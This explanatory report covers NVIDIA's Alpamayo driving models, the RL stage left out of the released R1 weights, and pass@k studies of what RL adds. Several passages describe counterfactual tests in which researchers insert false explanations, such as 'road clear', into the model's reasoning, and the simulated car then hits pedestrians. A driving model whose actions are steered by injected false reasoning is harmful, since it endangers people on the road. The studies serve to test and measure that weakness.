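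In the second row, where Cao and colleagues rewarded only the explanation, the explanations improved but consistency dropped and the paths got slightly worse. RL can therefore improve or worsen a given measure, depending on the rewards. An outsider who knew only that NVIDIA's finished model had an additional RL stage could not have predicted whether that stage raised or lowered consistency.

The gains also call for caution because the grading overlaps with the training. The critic that scored the explanations used the same kind of rubric as the training reward, and the consistency score measures what the consistency reward trained. A model usually improves on the measure it is trained on, so the gains are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that a human expert would find the explanations 45% better. Path error and close encounters relate more directly to driving, though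 the third reward targets them too.

The sample size is also unclear. Cao and colleagues say they evaluated these models on "the full CoC dataset", meaning the 700,000 Chain of Causation segments, which they also used for SFT and RL. They test on held-out segments elsewhere in the paper and may have done so here. The table has no margins of error.

Several of the paper's other headline results don't depend on RL. The 12% improvement in planning accuracy on difficult cases comes from comparing a model fine-tuned on explanations and paths with one fine-tuned on paths alone. The same comparison produced the results from AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator, in which the model's decisions change what it sees next. With explanations, the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, a reduction of 35%, and the share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%. The test used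 only 75 scenes, so the drop in close encounters is a change of about one scene and well within the margin of error. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the model family, credits the paper with a 35% reduction in close encounters instead, so the figure needs checking before anyone repeats it.

### What outsiders could download

NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1's weights on Hugging Face on 3 December 2025. The code repository's README states that the release does not include reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, navigation input, meta-action output or general question answering. According to the model card, NVIDIA licenses the weights for non-commercial use, with commercial licences available on request, and releases the code for running the model under Apache 2.0.

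Navigation input tells the model which way the route goes. Its absence matters because a camera image can't show whether the driver intends to turn at the next junction. Cao and colleagues tested 0.5-billion-parameter models with and without the route. Among those trained to explain their driving, the error over six seconds was 0.794 metres with the route and 0.955 metres without it. The 12% improvement on difficult cases also came from models that had the route, so nobody could repeat that test with the released version.

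The other omissions make it harder to find the cause of a mistake. If the car drives towards a pedestrian, an evaluator can't find out by asking the model whether it sees anyone, because the released version doesn't support general questions. Without meta-actions, evaluators also have to write their own rules for deciding whether a path counts as "steer left" before they can measure consistency. NVIDIA's automatic labelling pipeline could have helped, but *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (March 2026) still listed it as coming soon.

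It is uncertain whether NVIDIA had a 10-billion-parameter model with RL to hold back. The paper reports RL results only for the small model. The card for the next version, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the gains of 45% and 37%, followed by a leftover internal note: "TODO: update the number when have 10B model. Reminder not to publish." Whoever wrote that note evidently had no 10-billion-parameter results. NVIDIA may have had an RL-trained checkpoint it had not finished testing, or it may not have trained one at that size yet. In the second case, NVIDIA had no finished large model to withhold in December, because it had tried the training method only on a small one.

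### What NVIDIA told its readers

NVIDIA's other pages were less clear than the README about the missing stage. NVIDIA wrote in its December announcement that reinforcement learning had "proven especially effective" for post-training the model and that researchers had seen a significant improvement in reasoning, but it gave no figures. In the next paragraph, it wrote that the model was available on GitHub and Hugging Face. Both statements were true, but a reader who took them together would have expected the download to include the improvement.

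NVIDIA doesn't correct that impression in the model card, where it describes the training data and links to the paper but doesn't mention RL. An evaluator who read the card and the paper but not the README could easily have published a test of the SFT weights as a test of the full method. On Hugging Face, a user named dedarrow complained that the model's explanations often contradicted its paths. The user had found the likely reason in the repository's FAQ and asked when NVIDIA would release an RL-trained checkpoint.

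NVIDIA's wording was more careful in January 2026, when it presented the model at the CES trade show and renamed it Alpamayo 1. It called the model "a base model" and credited its performance to the addition of reasoning, without mentioning RL. "Base model" is a loose description, since the weights had been through SFT, but it at least suggests that further training could follow. NVIDIA's August 2026 overview is less helpful, noting that the Hugging Face repository and the paper's title still use the name Alpamayo-R1 and that "both refer to the same artifact". The architecture is the same, but the paper's method includes a training stage that the released weights have not been through.

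### Which weights earned the model card's scores

NVIDIA's card gives two scores. In AlpaSim, the model scored 0.73 on 910 scenes. If NVIDIA used the paper's definition, the model drove an average of 0.73 kilometres between incidents, which include leaving the road and close encounters. On 937 difficult recorded situations, it had an error of 1.22 metres over 6.4 seconds. The card doesn't identify the checkpoint's training stage, but the scores probably belong to the released SFT weights, because the card describes a single model, version 1.0 with 10 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's overview later assigns the same two scores to Alpamayo 1. If so, outsiders can try to reproduce the scores to check that they have set the model up correctly.

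The scores can't show how much the model would gain from RL. The 1.22-metre error is for the best of six paths, chosen afterwards by comparing them with the human driver's path, which makes it analogous to pass@6. The paper's RL table instead uses the model's most likely path, so its errors of about 2 metres aren't comparable. RL could considerably improve the most likely path while barely changing the best of six, for example by teaching the model to prefer a better path that it already produced occasionally.

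### Later releases

NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 1.5 on 16 March 2026 and, according to its model card, published the weights on 19 March. This version was trained with RL, accepts navigation instructions and answers questions about a scene. The table covers the model family up to August 2026.

| Model | Weights published | Training and functions | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (10B) | 3 December 2025 | SFT; explanation and path | Non-commercial, then OpenMDW-1.1 |
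| Alpamayo 1.5 (10B) | 19 March 2026 | RL; adds navigation and question answering | At first for research and development, then OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super (34B) | 4 August 2026 | RL; adds meta-actions and all-round cameras | OpenMDW-1.1 |

Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.81 in AlpaSim and had an error of 1.11 metres. On test sets of the same sizes, it drove 11% further between incidents than Alpamayo 1 and its error was 9% smaller. NVIDIA attributed "particular improvements" to RL, but the new model also uses a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2. According to the two model cards, it learned from 3 million explanations instead of 700,000, along with 17 public datasets. Because all these changes were made together, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

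NVIDIA appears to have retested Alpamayo 1.5 under new conditions and kept the old figures for Alpamayo 1, so comparing the two in its overview could exaggerate the progress much further. The overview gives Alpamayo 1.5 an AlpaSim score of 1.37 and an error of 0.916 metres, compared with 0.73 and 1.22 metres for Alpamayo 1, which nearly doubles the AlpaSim score. But the scores for 1.5 differ from those on its own model card, and the overview describes newer test sets, with 913 scenes and 1,434 difficult situations.

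NVIDIA released scripts for SFT and RL in April 2026 and moved them to a separate repository in May, according to the update log in its README. It describes the RL scripts as a way to train Alpamayo 1 with customised rewards. Outsiders could now add the missing stage themselves, but they would be choosing their own rewards and data and producing their own further-trained model. To use a critic like the one in the paper, they would also need reference explanations for comparison. NVIDIA has published about 2,000 human-verified ones, so anyone working at the paper's scale would have to generate many more, for instance with the automatic labelling pipeline NVIDIA has since released.

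NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super, which has a 32-billion-parameter backbone, on 31 May 2026. It promised to release the weights that summer in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, which also introduced AlpaGym, a framework for RL inside the simulator. In the simulator, the model's decisions affect what happens next, whereas in training on recordings the other cars behave the same whatever the model does. NVIDIA released the weights in August under OpenMDW-1.1, which permits commercial use, and extended that licence to the whole Alpamayo family, so a carmaker can now build on the December 2025 weights without asking NVIDIA for permission.

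NVIDIA's August overview covers three models, none of them an RL-trained version of Alpamayo 1. A direct comparison would require two checkpoints that differ only in the RL stage, and the paper's small model is still the only published case in this family.

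## Alpamayo-R1: what outside tests could and could not establish

Outsiders could use Alpamayo-R1's released weights to test the model after SFT, but not to measure the effect of the RL stage that NVIDIA left out. That stage was meant partly to make the car's path agree with the explanation the model writes first. Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, had been through RL. Two groups compared it with R1, and both found that changing the explanation moved version 1.5's path more than R1's. RL may be the reason, but NVIDIA also gave version 1.5 a newer backbone and more training data, and neither group could separate the effects of the three changes.

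### What R1's weights supported on their own

Outside researchers can answer some questions with only the released weights. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran R1 on 1,996 real driving scenarios under eight kinds of image corruption, including dense fog and different strengths of sensor noise. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that, in that study, R1's path deviated 5.3 times more when the corruption also changed its explanation. A company running the December weights could use this result directly, for instance by treating a sudden change in the explanation as a warning. The result doesn't show that the changed explanation caused the deviation, because dense fog could disturb the explanation and the path separately.

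To find out whether the words affect the path, a researcher has to change the words and leave everything else alone. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber AV Labs in *VLADriveBench*, using R1, version 1.5 and another open driving model, ORION.

### Replacing the explanation

Alpamayo's action expert generates the path from the image features and the internal state that the backbone builds up as it writes its one-sentence explanation. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the model's sentence with one of their own, ran it through the backbone in the same way, and gave the resulting state to the action expert. They kept the images, the car's recent movement and the random seed the same. The action expert therefore received the same input as if the model had written the new sentence itself.

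They used three replacement sentences in the style of Alpamayo's own. One is an instruction to accelerate because the road is clear. Another reads "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane", and the third replaces the pedestrian with a stationary car. They inserted these sentences in simulations of empty roads, where the images contained no reason to stop.

Inserting text could disturb the model even if the words didn't matter. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues converted the model's own sentence to text and back, then inserted it through the same procedure. They call this check selfsplice. The predicted paths were identical to the originals in all 12 runs of version 1.5 and all 10 of R1. So if the path changes when a different sentence is inserted, that sentence must be the cause.

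Nguyen and colleagues' results for ORION show why this kind of test is needed. ORION's explanations agreed with its actions more consistently than Alpamayo's did, yet inserted text changed its planned path in ways that did not depend on the text's meaning. When the researchers took an explanation that had once accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of another drive, ORION planned to travel 0.44 metres less over the next three seconds, on average. The reduction was 0.43 metres with the same words in random order, and 0.85 metres with the single word "depicts" repeated. A text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made ORION plan to drive slightly further.

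### What false explanations did to version 1.5

In the open-loop test, Nguyen and colleagues compared the paths the model predicted with and without each replacement sentence, while the car kept following the original path. The table shows the average change in how far the model planned to travel in the next two seconds.

| Replacement sentence | Version 1.5, urban road (7 seeds) | Version 1.5, suburban road (5 seeds) | R1 (10 seeds) |
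|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, road clear | +0.083 m | +0.233 m | +0.051 m |
| Stop for pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.334 m | −0.043 m |
| Stop for stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.328 m | −0.066 m |

Version 1.5 responded in the right direction to every sentence on both roads. A third of a metre is small for a car that may cover 17 metres in two seconds, but in a real drive the changes add up. In the closed-loop test, the car drove the altered path and received a new false sentence at each step. After 5.9 seconds on the urban road, the stationary-car sentence had left the car 20.1 metres behind its normal position (95% interval 17.1 to 23.0), and the pedestrian sentence had left it 14.9 metres behind (7.9 to 21.9).

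Inserting the sentence about accelerating made no measurable difference in the closed-loop test on that road. On the suburban road, version 1.5 hallucinated speed bumps and animals and failed to finish the route in all four normal attempts, but it finished every time with the sentence inserted.

Nguyen and colleagues then placed obstacles in the simulated road and kept inserting a sentence saying the road was clear. Without the false sentence, version 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false sentence had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the words can override the visual input when the obstacle is visually small, but not when it dominates the image. Four trials per condition are too few to estimate a crash rate, but they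 show that a wrong explanation can cause a collision the model would otherwise have avoided.

The researchers reported a shuffled-word test for ORION but not for Alpamayo. The direction of the responses is good evidence that version 1.5 uses the sentence's meaning, but the model could be reacting mainly to the opening words "Accelerate" and "Stop".

### The weaker effect in R1

Nguyen and colleagues describe R1's responses as three to five times weaker than those of version 1.5, but the averages in the table give a wider range. Version 1.5's response on the urban road was 1.6 times R1's for acceleration, 8.0 times for the pedestrian and 5.9 times for the stationary car. Its responses on the suburban road were 4.6, 7.8 and 5.0 times R1's. The appendix doesn't name the road used for R1, so it is unclear which set of ratios is the right comparison. In both sets, R1 reacted much less than version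 1.5 to the two stop sentences.

The statistical evidence for R1's responses was also weaker. The p-values for the three sentences are 0.037, 0.025 and 0.008, so only the stationary-car effect would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three sentences. All three effects are in the expected direction.

The paper also measures effect size with Cohen's d, the average effect divided by its spread, but its figures for R1 and version 1.5 aren't comparable. For the stationary-car sentence, d is −1.08 for R1 and −1.04 for version 1.5, which seems to contradict the claim that R1's effects are weaker. But for R1, Nguyen and colleagues divided by the spread between the averages of the ten runs. For version 1.5 they evidently used the much larger spread between individual steps, because a d of −1.04 across seven runs would give a p-value of about 0.03, and they report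 one below a billionth.

R1 drove too erratically on these roads for a clean closed-loop test, so the collision trials cover only version 1.5.

### Is RL the reason?

According to Nguyen and colleagues, version 1.5 has a stronger backbone and more training data than R1, as well as RL, so RL may not explain all of the difference between the models. They nevertheless write that this difference "shows the impact of RL". Elsewhere they write more cautiously that R1's weaker effects "likely reflect" the absence of RL.

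Either of these changes could have produced the result without RL. A model trained on four times as many explanations paired with paths has had more chances to learn that the words predict the path. A stronger backbone might also represent the sentence in a form the action expert can use more easily. Nguyen and colleagues' other results show that the two models differ in more than how they use their explanations. When R1 mentioned a green traffic light 10 to 20 metres away, it named the right colour 41% of the time, compared with 92% for version 1.5. This improvement could come from the backbone, the data or the RL reward for good explanations.

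NVIDIA's consistency reward also might not strengthen the effect Nguyen and colleagues measured. A model can earn that reward by following its sentence more closely, or by writing a sentence that better describes the path it was going to take anyway. Only the first would make the model respond more to a false sentence.

If RL had made the explanations more consistent in general, version 1.5's own explanations should match its speed more often than R1's do. Nguyen and colleagues measured this in 20 combinations of situation and distance. Version 1.5 scored higher in 11, lower in 7 and the same in 2. The measure may partly explain this mixed result, because Alpamayo tends to slow down early and then keep writing that it should slow down when it is barely moving.

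RL is still a plausible cause. In NVIDIA's experiment on the small model, where only the rewards changed, adding the consistency reward raised consistency considerably. If RL had the same effect on the large model, anyone who tested only R1 would have underestimated the risk that a mistaken explanation from the finished model could steer the car into a pedestrian. A missing training stage can therefore make a released model look safer in one respect than the finished one, even if the stage improves driving overall.

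### Why Uber tested in an unfamiliar simulator

NVIDIA trained both Alpamayo models on its own recordings of real roads. Nguyen and colleagues write that licensing restrictions prevented them from testing on similar data, so they used CARLA, an open driving simulator. ORION had been trained on data from CARLA, but the simulator's computer-generated streets look quite different from the real roads in Alpamayo's training data.

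The paper doesn't identify the licence or the clause. University researchers in South Korea and Virginia tested Alpamayo on NVIDIA's recordings or on scenes reconstructed from them, so the material wasn't closed to everyone. Uber has a commercial interest in self-driving cars, and NVIDIA had first released R1's weights for non-commercial use, so terms for companies may have been the obstacle, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

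Nguyen and colleagues call their effect sizes upper bounds because of the simulator. The action expert draws on both the images and the sentence. If the images look unfamiliar, the model probably extracts less useful information from them, and the sentence has more influence on the path. On real roads the images would have more influence, so a false sentence should move the path less. Nguyen and colleagues expect the effects to keep the same direction, because the action expert would still have access to the sentence.

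The reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't limit the ratio between the two models. R1's erratic driving suggests that CARLA's images may have confused it more than they confused version 1.5, so a test on real images could widen or narrow the gap. Nguyen and colleagues ask teams with suitable data, NVIDIA in particular, to repeat the test. The open weights let Uber run the model, but data restrictions made its test less informative.

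### A similar test on real recordings

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST published *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a comparison that used real images. They tested R1 and version 1.5 on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's public dataset, in the format the models expect. They edited each explanation in several ways and measured how far the path moved, averaged over its whole length. As a control, they reworded the explanation without changing its meaning and subtracted the movement this caused.

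| Edit to the explanation | R1 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.219 m | 0.005 m |
| Replaced with meaningless filler | 0.027 m | 0.098 m |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.070 m | 0.475 m |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.101 m | 0.600 m |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.483 m | 0.639 m |

Version 1.5 responded more than R1 to all three edits that changed the decision, by factors of 6.8, 5.9 and 1.3. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' finding that version 1.5 depends more on its explanation, and removes the objection that the finding might apply only to CARLA. The missing shuffled-word test is also less of a concern, because meaningless filler moved version 1.5's path much less than a false decision did.

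The comparison doesn't help answer the question about RL. It would be a clean test of RL if the two models "differ only in post-training", as Manalu and colleagues write, but NVIDIA's model cards and Nguyen and colleagues' description both contradict that claim.

The two groups draw almost opposite conclusions from results in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of version 1.5's explanations strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues call the connection weak. They judge it against different baselines. Manalu and colleagues compared text edits with blanking out the camera images, which moved version 1.5's path by 3.28 metres. The most effective text edit had a fifth of that effect. This is a demanding standard, because a driver who can't see has lost much more than one who has misjudged a single decision. The same text edit moved the end of the 6.4-second path by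 2.1 metres, which could matter a great deal beside a parked car.

Deleting version 1.5's explanation changed the model's path no more than rewording the explanation did. When the explanation is missing, the images apparently provide most of the information needed to plan the path, but a false explanation can still make the path wrong.

### Left, right and the coin toss

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the unedited explanations describe what the car does. They took the scenes in which a model's explanation included a move to the left or right, then checked whether the path ended on that side. It did in 59 of 121 scenes for R1 and 71 of 155 for version 1.5.

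| Model | Stated side reached | Rate | 95% interval (Wilson) | Expected from a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 40.0% to 57.6% | 60.5 |
| Version 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 38.2% to 53.7% | 77.5 |

Both intervals include 50%, so neither model can be distinguished from chance, and the three-point difference between them is well within the margin of error. At the median, version 1.5's paths that should have gone left ended only a centimetre from those that should have gone right. AutoVLA, another driving model, reached the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset.

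Bends in the road may have distorted the result of Manalu and colleagues' test, which, taken at face value, shows that the direction in an Alpamayo explanation does not predict where the car will go. The test measures left and right from the direction the car faces at the start, and Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for bends. In an example from Yu and colleagues, version 1.5's explanation was that the car would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car's path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading. The lane itself curved to the right, and within the lane the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The path matched the explanation, but a test based on the endpoint would count it as a contradiction.

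Bends can explain the whole result only if they hide almost every manoeuvre. Suppose the endpoint shows the manoeuvre correctly in a share s of the scenes and is equally likely to fall on either side in the rest. A model that always did what it wrote would reach the stated side in 50% + s/2 of cases. For version 1.5, the top of the interval is 53.7%, so s would be at most about 7%. If the model did what it wrote only 74% of the time, s could be as high as 15%.

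The endpoint also barely changes when a car moves around an obstacle and returns to its lane within 6.4 seconds, and if the car was already turned to the left at the start, straightening up would take it to the right. Such cases may be common, because Alpamayo's text often describes small nudges within a lane. AutoVLA's high score could mean that its paths match its text better, or that its text mentions a direction mainly at junctions, where the endpoint is a good measure of direction. Manalu and colleagues could check which by measuring each path's position relative to its lane.

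### How these results fit with NVIDIA's consistency figures

Yu and colleagues made such lane-relative comparisons for version 1.5, using NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator with scenes rebuilt from real drives. Their dataset, DriveAlignBench, contains 150 explanations, each paired with the path that followed. They first checked whether each explanation was true to the scene, safe and logical, and judged 100 of them reliable. Most of the other 50 described something the images didn't support. For 74 of the 100 reliable explanations, the path carried out the stated manoeuvre (95% interval 65% to 82%).

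Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so 74% isn't an estimate for ordinary driving. A second person independently labelled only ten of the pairs. Still, the figure is far above what Manalu and colleagues' endpoint test would suggest. It covers changes of speed as well as direction, and excludes explanations that were already wrong. Yu and colleagues also judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with only 2 of the 74 that matched.

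Yu and colleagues also tested their own version of the automatic rule behind NVIDIA's consistency reward, rebuilt from the description in *Alpamayo-R1*. It found 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs. NVIDIA's original may work better, since Yu and colleagues had to choose their own thresholds and phrases. But their result suggests that a model's score under such a rule could rise considerably without human judges seeing a comparable improvement.

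The main results can all be correct, because they answer different questions about different models and scenes.

| Test | Model | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's consistency score | 0.5B model, before and after RL | Do speed and steering labels match the text? | 0.62, then 0.85 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | R1 and 1.5, in CARLA | Does a false sentence change the planned speed? | Yes, much more in 1.5 |
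| Manalu and colleagues, endpoint test | R1 and 1.5, real recordings | Does the path end on the stated side? | 49% and 46% |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.5, rebuilt real scenes | Does a person think the path matches a reliable explanation? | 74% |

A sentence can influence a path without describing it well. A false order to stop may slow version 1.5 down even if, without that order, the model often writes "nudge left" and then follows a road that bends to the right. A model could also do well on one test and badly on the other, because Nguyen and colleagues tested speed while Manalu and colleagues' endpoint test concerned direction.

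### What version 1.5 added

With version 1.5, outsiders could test an RL-trained Alpamayo model directly instead of guessing its behaviour from R1. Version 1.5 could also answer questions about a scene, a function that NVIDIA had left out of R1. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used this function to ask the model 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the green light had been red.

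Version 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its starting point, scored 70.6%. They marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it, so the scores also reflect formatting. Version 1.5 still predicted paths well, with the fourth-lowest error of the 13 models tested. Testing only the paths would not have revealed how badly it answered the questions.

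Chembu and colleagues attribute much of the variation between driving models to their reward designs, and argue that tying a model's reasoning to its paths does the most damage. For version 1.5, these claims face the same objection as Nguyen and colleagues' claim about RL. All of NVIDIA's driving training, including imitation of human drivers and SFT on explanations, took place between Cosmos-Reason-2 and version 1.5. The 34-point drop is the combined effect of these stages, and RL's share could be large, small or even negative.

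In a single scene, they also replaced version 1.5's explanation with contradictory ones, and the model's path didn't change. This doesn't refute the larger tests, which averaged the effect over many situations. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

### The comparison that would isolate RL

Isolating the effect of RL requires checkpoints of the same model from before and after RL, and a study with an author at NVIDIA Research may have had such a pair. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared the SFT and RL checkpoints of the Alpamayo family on 200 samples and asked a person to judge the explanations. RL often improved the path even when the explanation was unchanged or worse. If the checkpoints were R1 and version 1.5, this comparison has the same confounds as the others. An internal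 pair that differed only in RL would avoid them.

Foutter and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on their own driving model. They started several RL runs from one SFT checkpoint, changed only the reward between runs, and tested the resulting models on about 20,000 held-out scenarios from Germany. They used Google's Gemini to judge whether each path matched the decision stated in the explanation.

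| Main reward in RL | Path error | Path matches stated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 6.12 m | 60.1% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 73.6% |
| Path accuracy, with tests using swapped explanations | 4.20 m | 73.4% |
| Agreement with an expert's explanation | 4.28 m | 78.3% |
| Consistency, judged by a trained critic | 4.32 m | 82.5% |
| Explanations that predict the answer | 5.55 m | 51.6% |

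The 82.5% may be somewhat too high because the critic had learned from Gemini's judgements. In the other rows, as in NVIDIA's small-model results, the choice of reward determined whether RL raised or lowered consistency. Even a reward for accurate paths alone raised it by more than 13 points, while the reward for explanations that predict the answer lowered it by more than 8.

Outsiders could apply the same design to R1. They would measure how the December weights respond to false explanations on real recordings, train those weights with NVIDIA's published RL scripts, and repeat the test. Giving a second copy a similar amount of extra SFT would show whether any further training has the same effect. These experiments would still test only the outsiders' own RL stage. To let them test NVIDIA's, the company would have to publish the version 1.5 checkpoint from just before RL. Anyone could then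 compare version 1.5 before and after RL without training a model themselves.

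## Can the checkpoint before reinforcement learning predict the model after it?

Researchers have trained many pairs of language models that differ only in RL, though NVIDIA has not published such a pair of large Alpamayo checkpoints. Researchers use these pairs to debate whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. If RL only improves reliability, sampling enough answers from the earlier checkpoint should show what the finished model can do. Experiments on mathematics and code mostly support this view, but they also show that the earlier checkpoint poorly predicts how often the finished model will succeed on a single attempt.

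### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the dispute depends on pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Evaluators don't know p, and substituting the observed success rate underestimates pass@k on average. For the primes question, with two correct answers out of eight, this substitution gives 68% for four attempts, while the standard estimator gives 79%.

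The standard estimator avoids this error. The evaluator considers every possible group of k collected answers to a problem and calculates the share of groups that contain at least one correct answer. Each group is a fair sample of k attempts, so averaging over them introduces no bias. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its problems.

An invented benchmark with two problems shows why the choice of k matters. The base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves A 90% of the time but never solves B.

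| | 1 attempt | 21 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.5% | 50.3% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL model is far better. With 21 or more, the base model is ahead, because it eventually solves both problems and the RL model only ever solves one. The RL model is therefore the better choice for answering questions, but the base model is more useful for learning which problems a model can solve at all.

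### The case that RL only improves reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other groups had trained with RL on mathematics. Both versions received the same prompts, without solved examples, and generated up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL models were ahead when k, the number of answers per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

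They also trained a model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it at intervals on 821 others.

| RL training steps | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's single-attempt score nearly tripled to 28.3%, while the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. An evaluator with only the base model could not predict the 28.3% well from either of its scores, because the single-attempt score is much too low and the score over 256 attempts is much too high.

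Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL model solved. That starting model was instruction-tuned, so the coding comparison is closer to the case of a developer who releases a checkpoint after SFT.

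The paper's conclusion is stronger than some of its data support. Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" RL models across all benchmarks as k increases. But when they compared six RL algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six RL models still scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three of the six also scored higher on the Omni-MATH test problems, by less than a percentage point. The evidence that the base model could have written the RL model's reasoning comes from only two AIME problems, for which the base model assigned high probabilities to the RL model's answers.

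Yue and colleagues found a different pattern for distillation from a stronger model. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k they tested. A checkpoint from before a distillation stage, such as the last stage of Solar Open 2, is therefore a less reliable guide to what the finished model can solve.

### How many attempts RL is worth

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. They trained Qwen3 base models with RL and sampled 512 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

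| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after RL | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

The base models caught up with the RL models somewhere between 128 and 256 attempts, later than many of Yue and colleagues' base models did. Both base models were roughly as likely to solve a problem in four attempts as the RL models were in one. That ratio didn't hold on MATH-500, where the same 4-billion-parameter RL model solved 84.4% on a single attempt and its base model reached only 82.9% with 16. Evaluators therefore can't use a base model's pass@4 as a general forecast of the finished model's score. The number of base-model attempts that match one RL-model attempt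 depends on the benchmark, and an outsider can't measure it without the RL model.

### What reward training would do in theory

RL with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows what the earlier checkpoint could reveal under ideal conditions. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the earlier checkpoint gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The developer wants new probabilities π(y) that maximise

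J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence from the earlier checkpoint, and β sets how heavily it counts. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, describe a token-by-token version of this objective as the common core of several RL methods. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

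where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting that into J leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL[π ‖ π*]

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π = π*. At this maximum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

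Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 before reinforcement learning, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.25. The first answer gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁴, or 5.46, and the second keeps its weight of 0.9. The first answer's new probability is 5.46 / (5.46 + 0.9), or 0.86.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β) on every problem. Someone who knows β and has measured the earlier checkpoint's success rates could calculate the finished model's rates without testing it. Problems would keep their order of difficulty, and all would become easier except those with a success rate of zero, which would stay at zero.

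An evaluator could even imitate the finished model by sampling answers from the earlier checkpoint. With β = 0.25, they would keep every correct answer and keep each wrong one with a probability of e⁻⁴, or about 2%. They would need about nine draws on average for each answer they kept, and 86% of the kept answers would be correct. However, they would need the answer key to decide which answers to keep, while the finished model can answer without one.

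### Why real training departs from the theory

In theory, RL can't lower a model's score at any k, because the success rate on each problem either rises or stays at zero. In the invented benchmark, raising A from 5% to 90% multiplies its odds by 171. The same factor would raise B from 2% to 78%, but B fell to zero. A drop like that, or the falling scores at k = 256 in Yue and colleagues' own training, must come from differences between real training and the ideal.

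One cause is that the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, which happens 85% of the time with eight attempts at B. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to solving new problems with standard RL, because the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal. Meanwhile, each success on A changes weights that the model also uses for B, an effect the formula leaves out because it treats every prompt separately.

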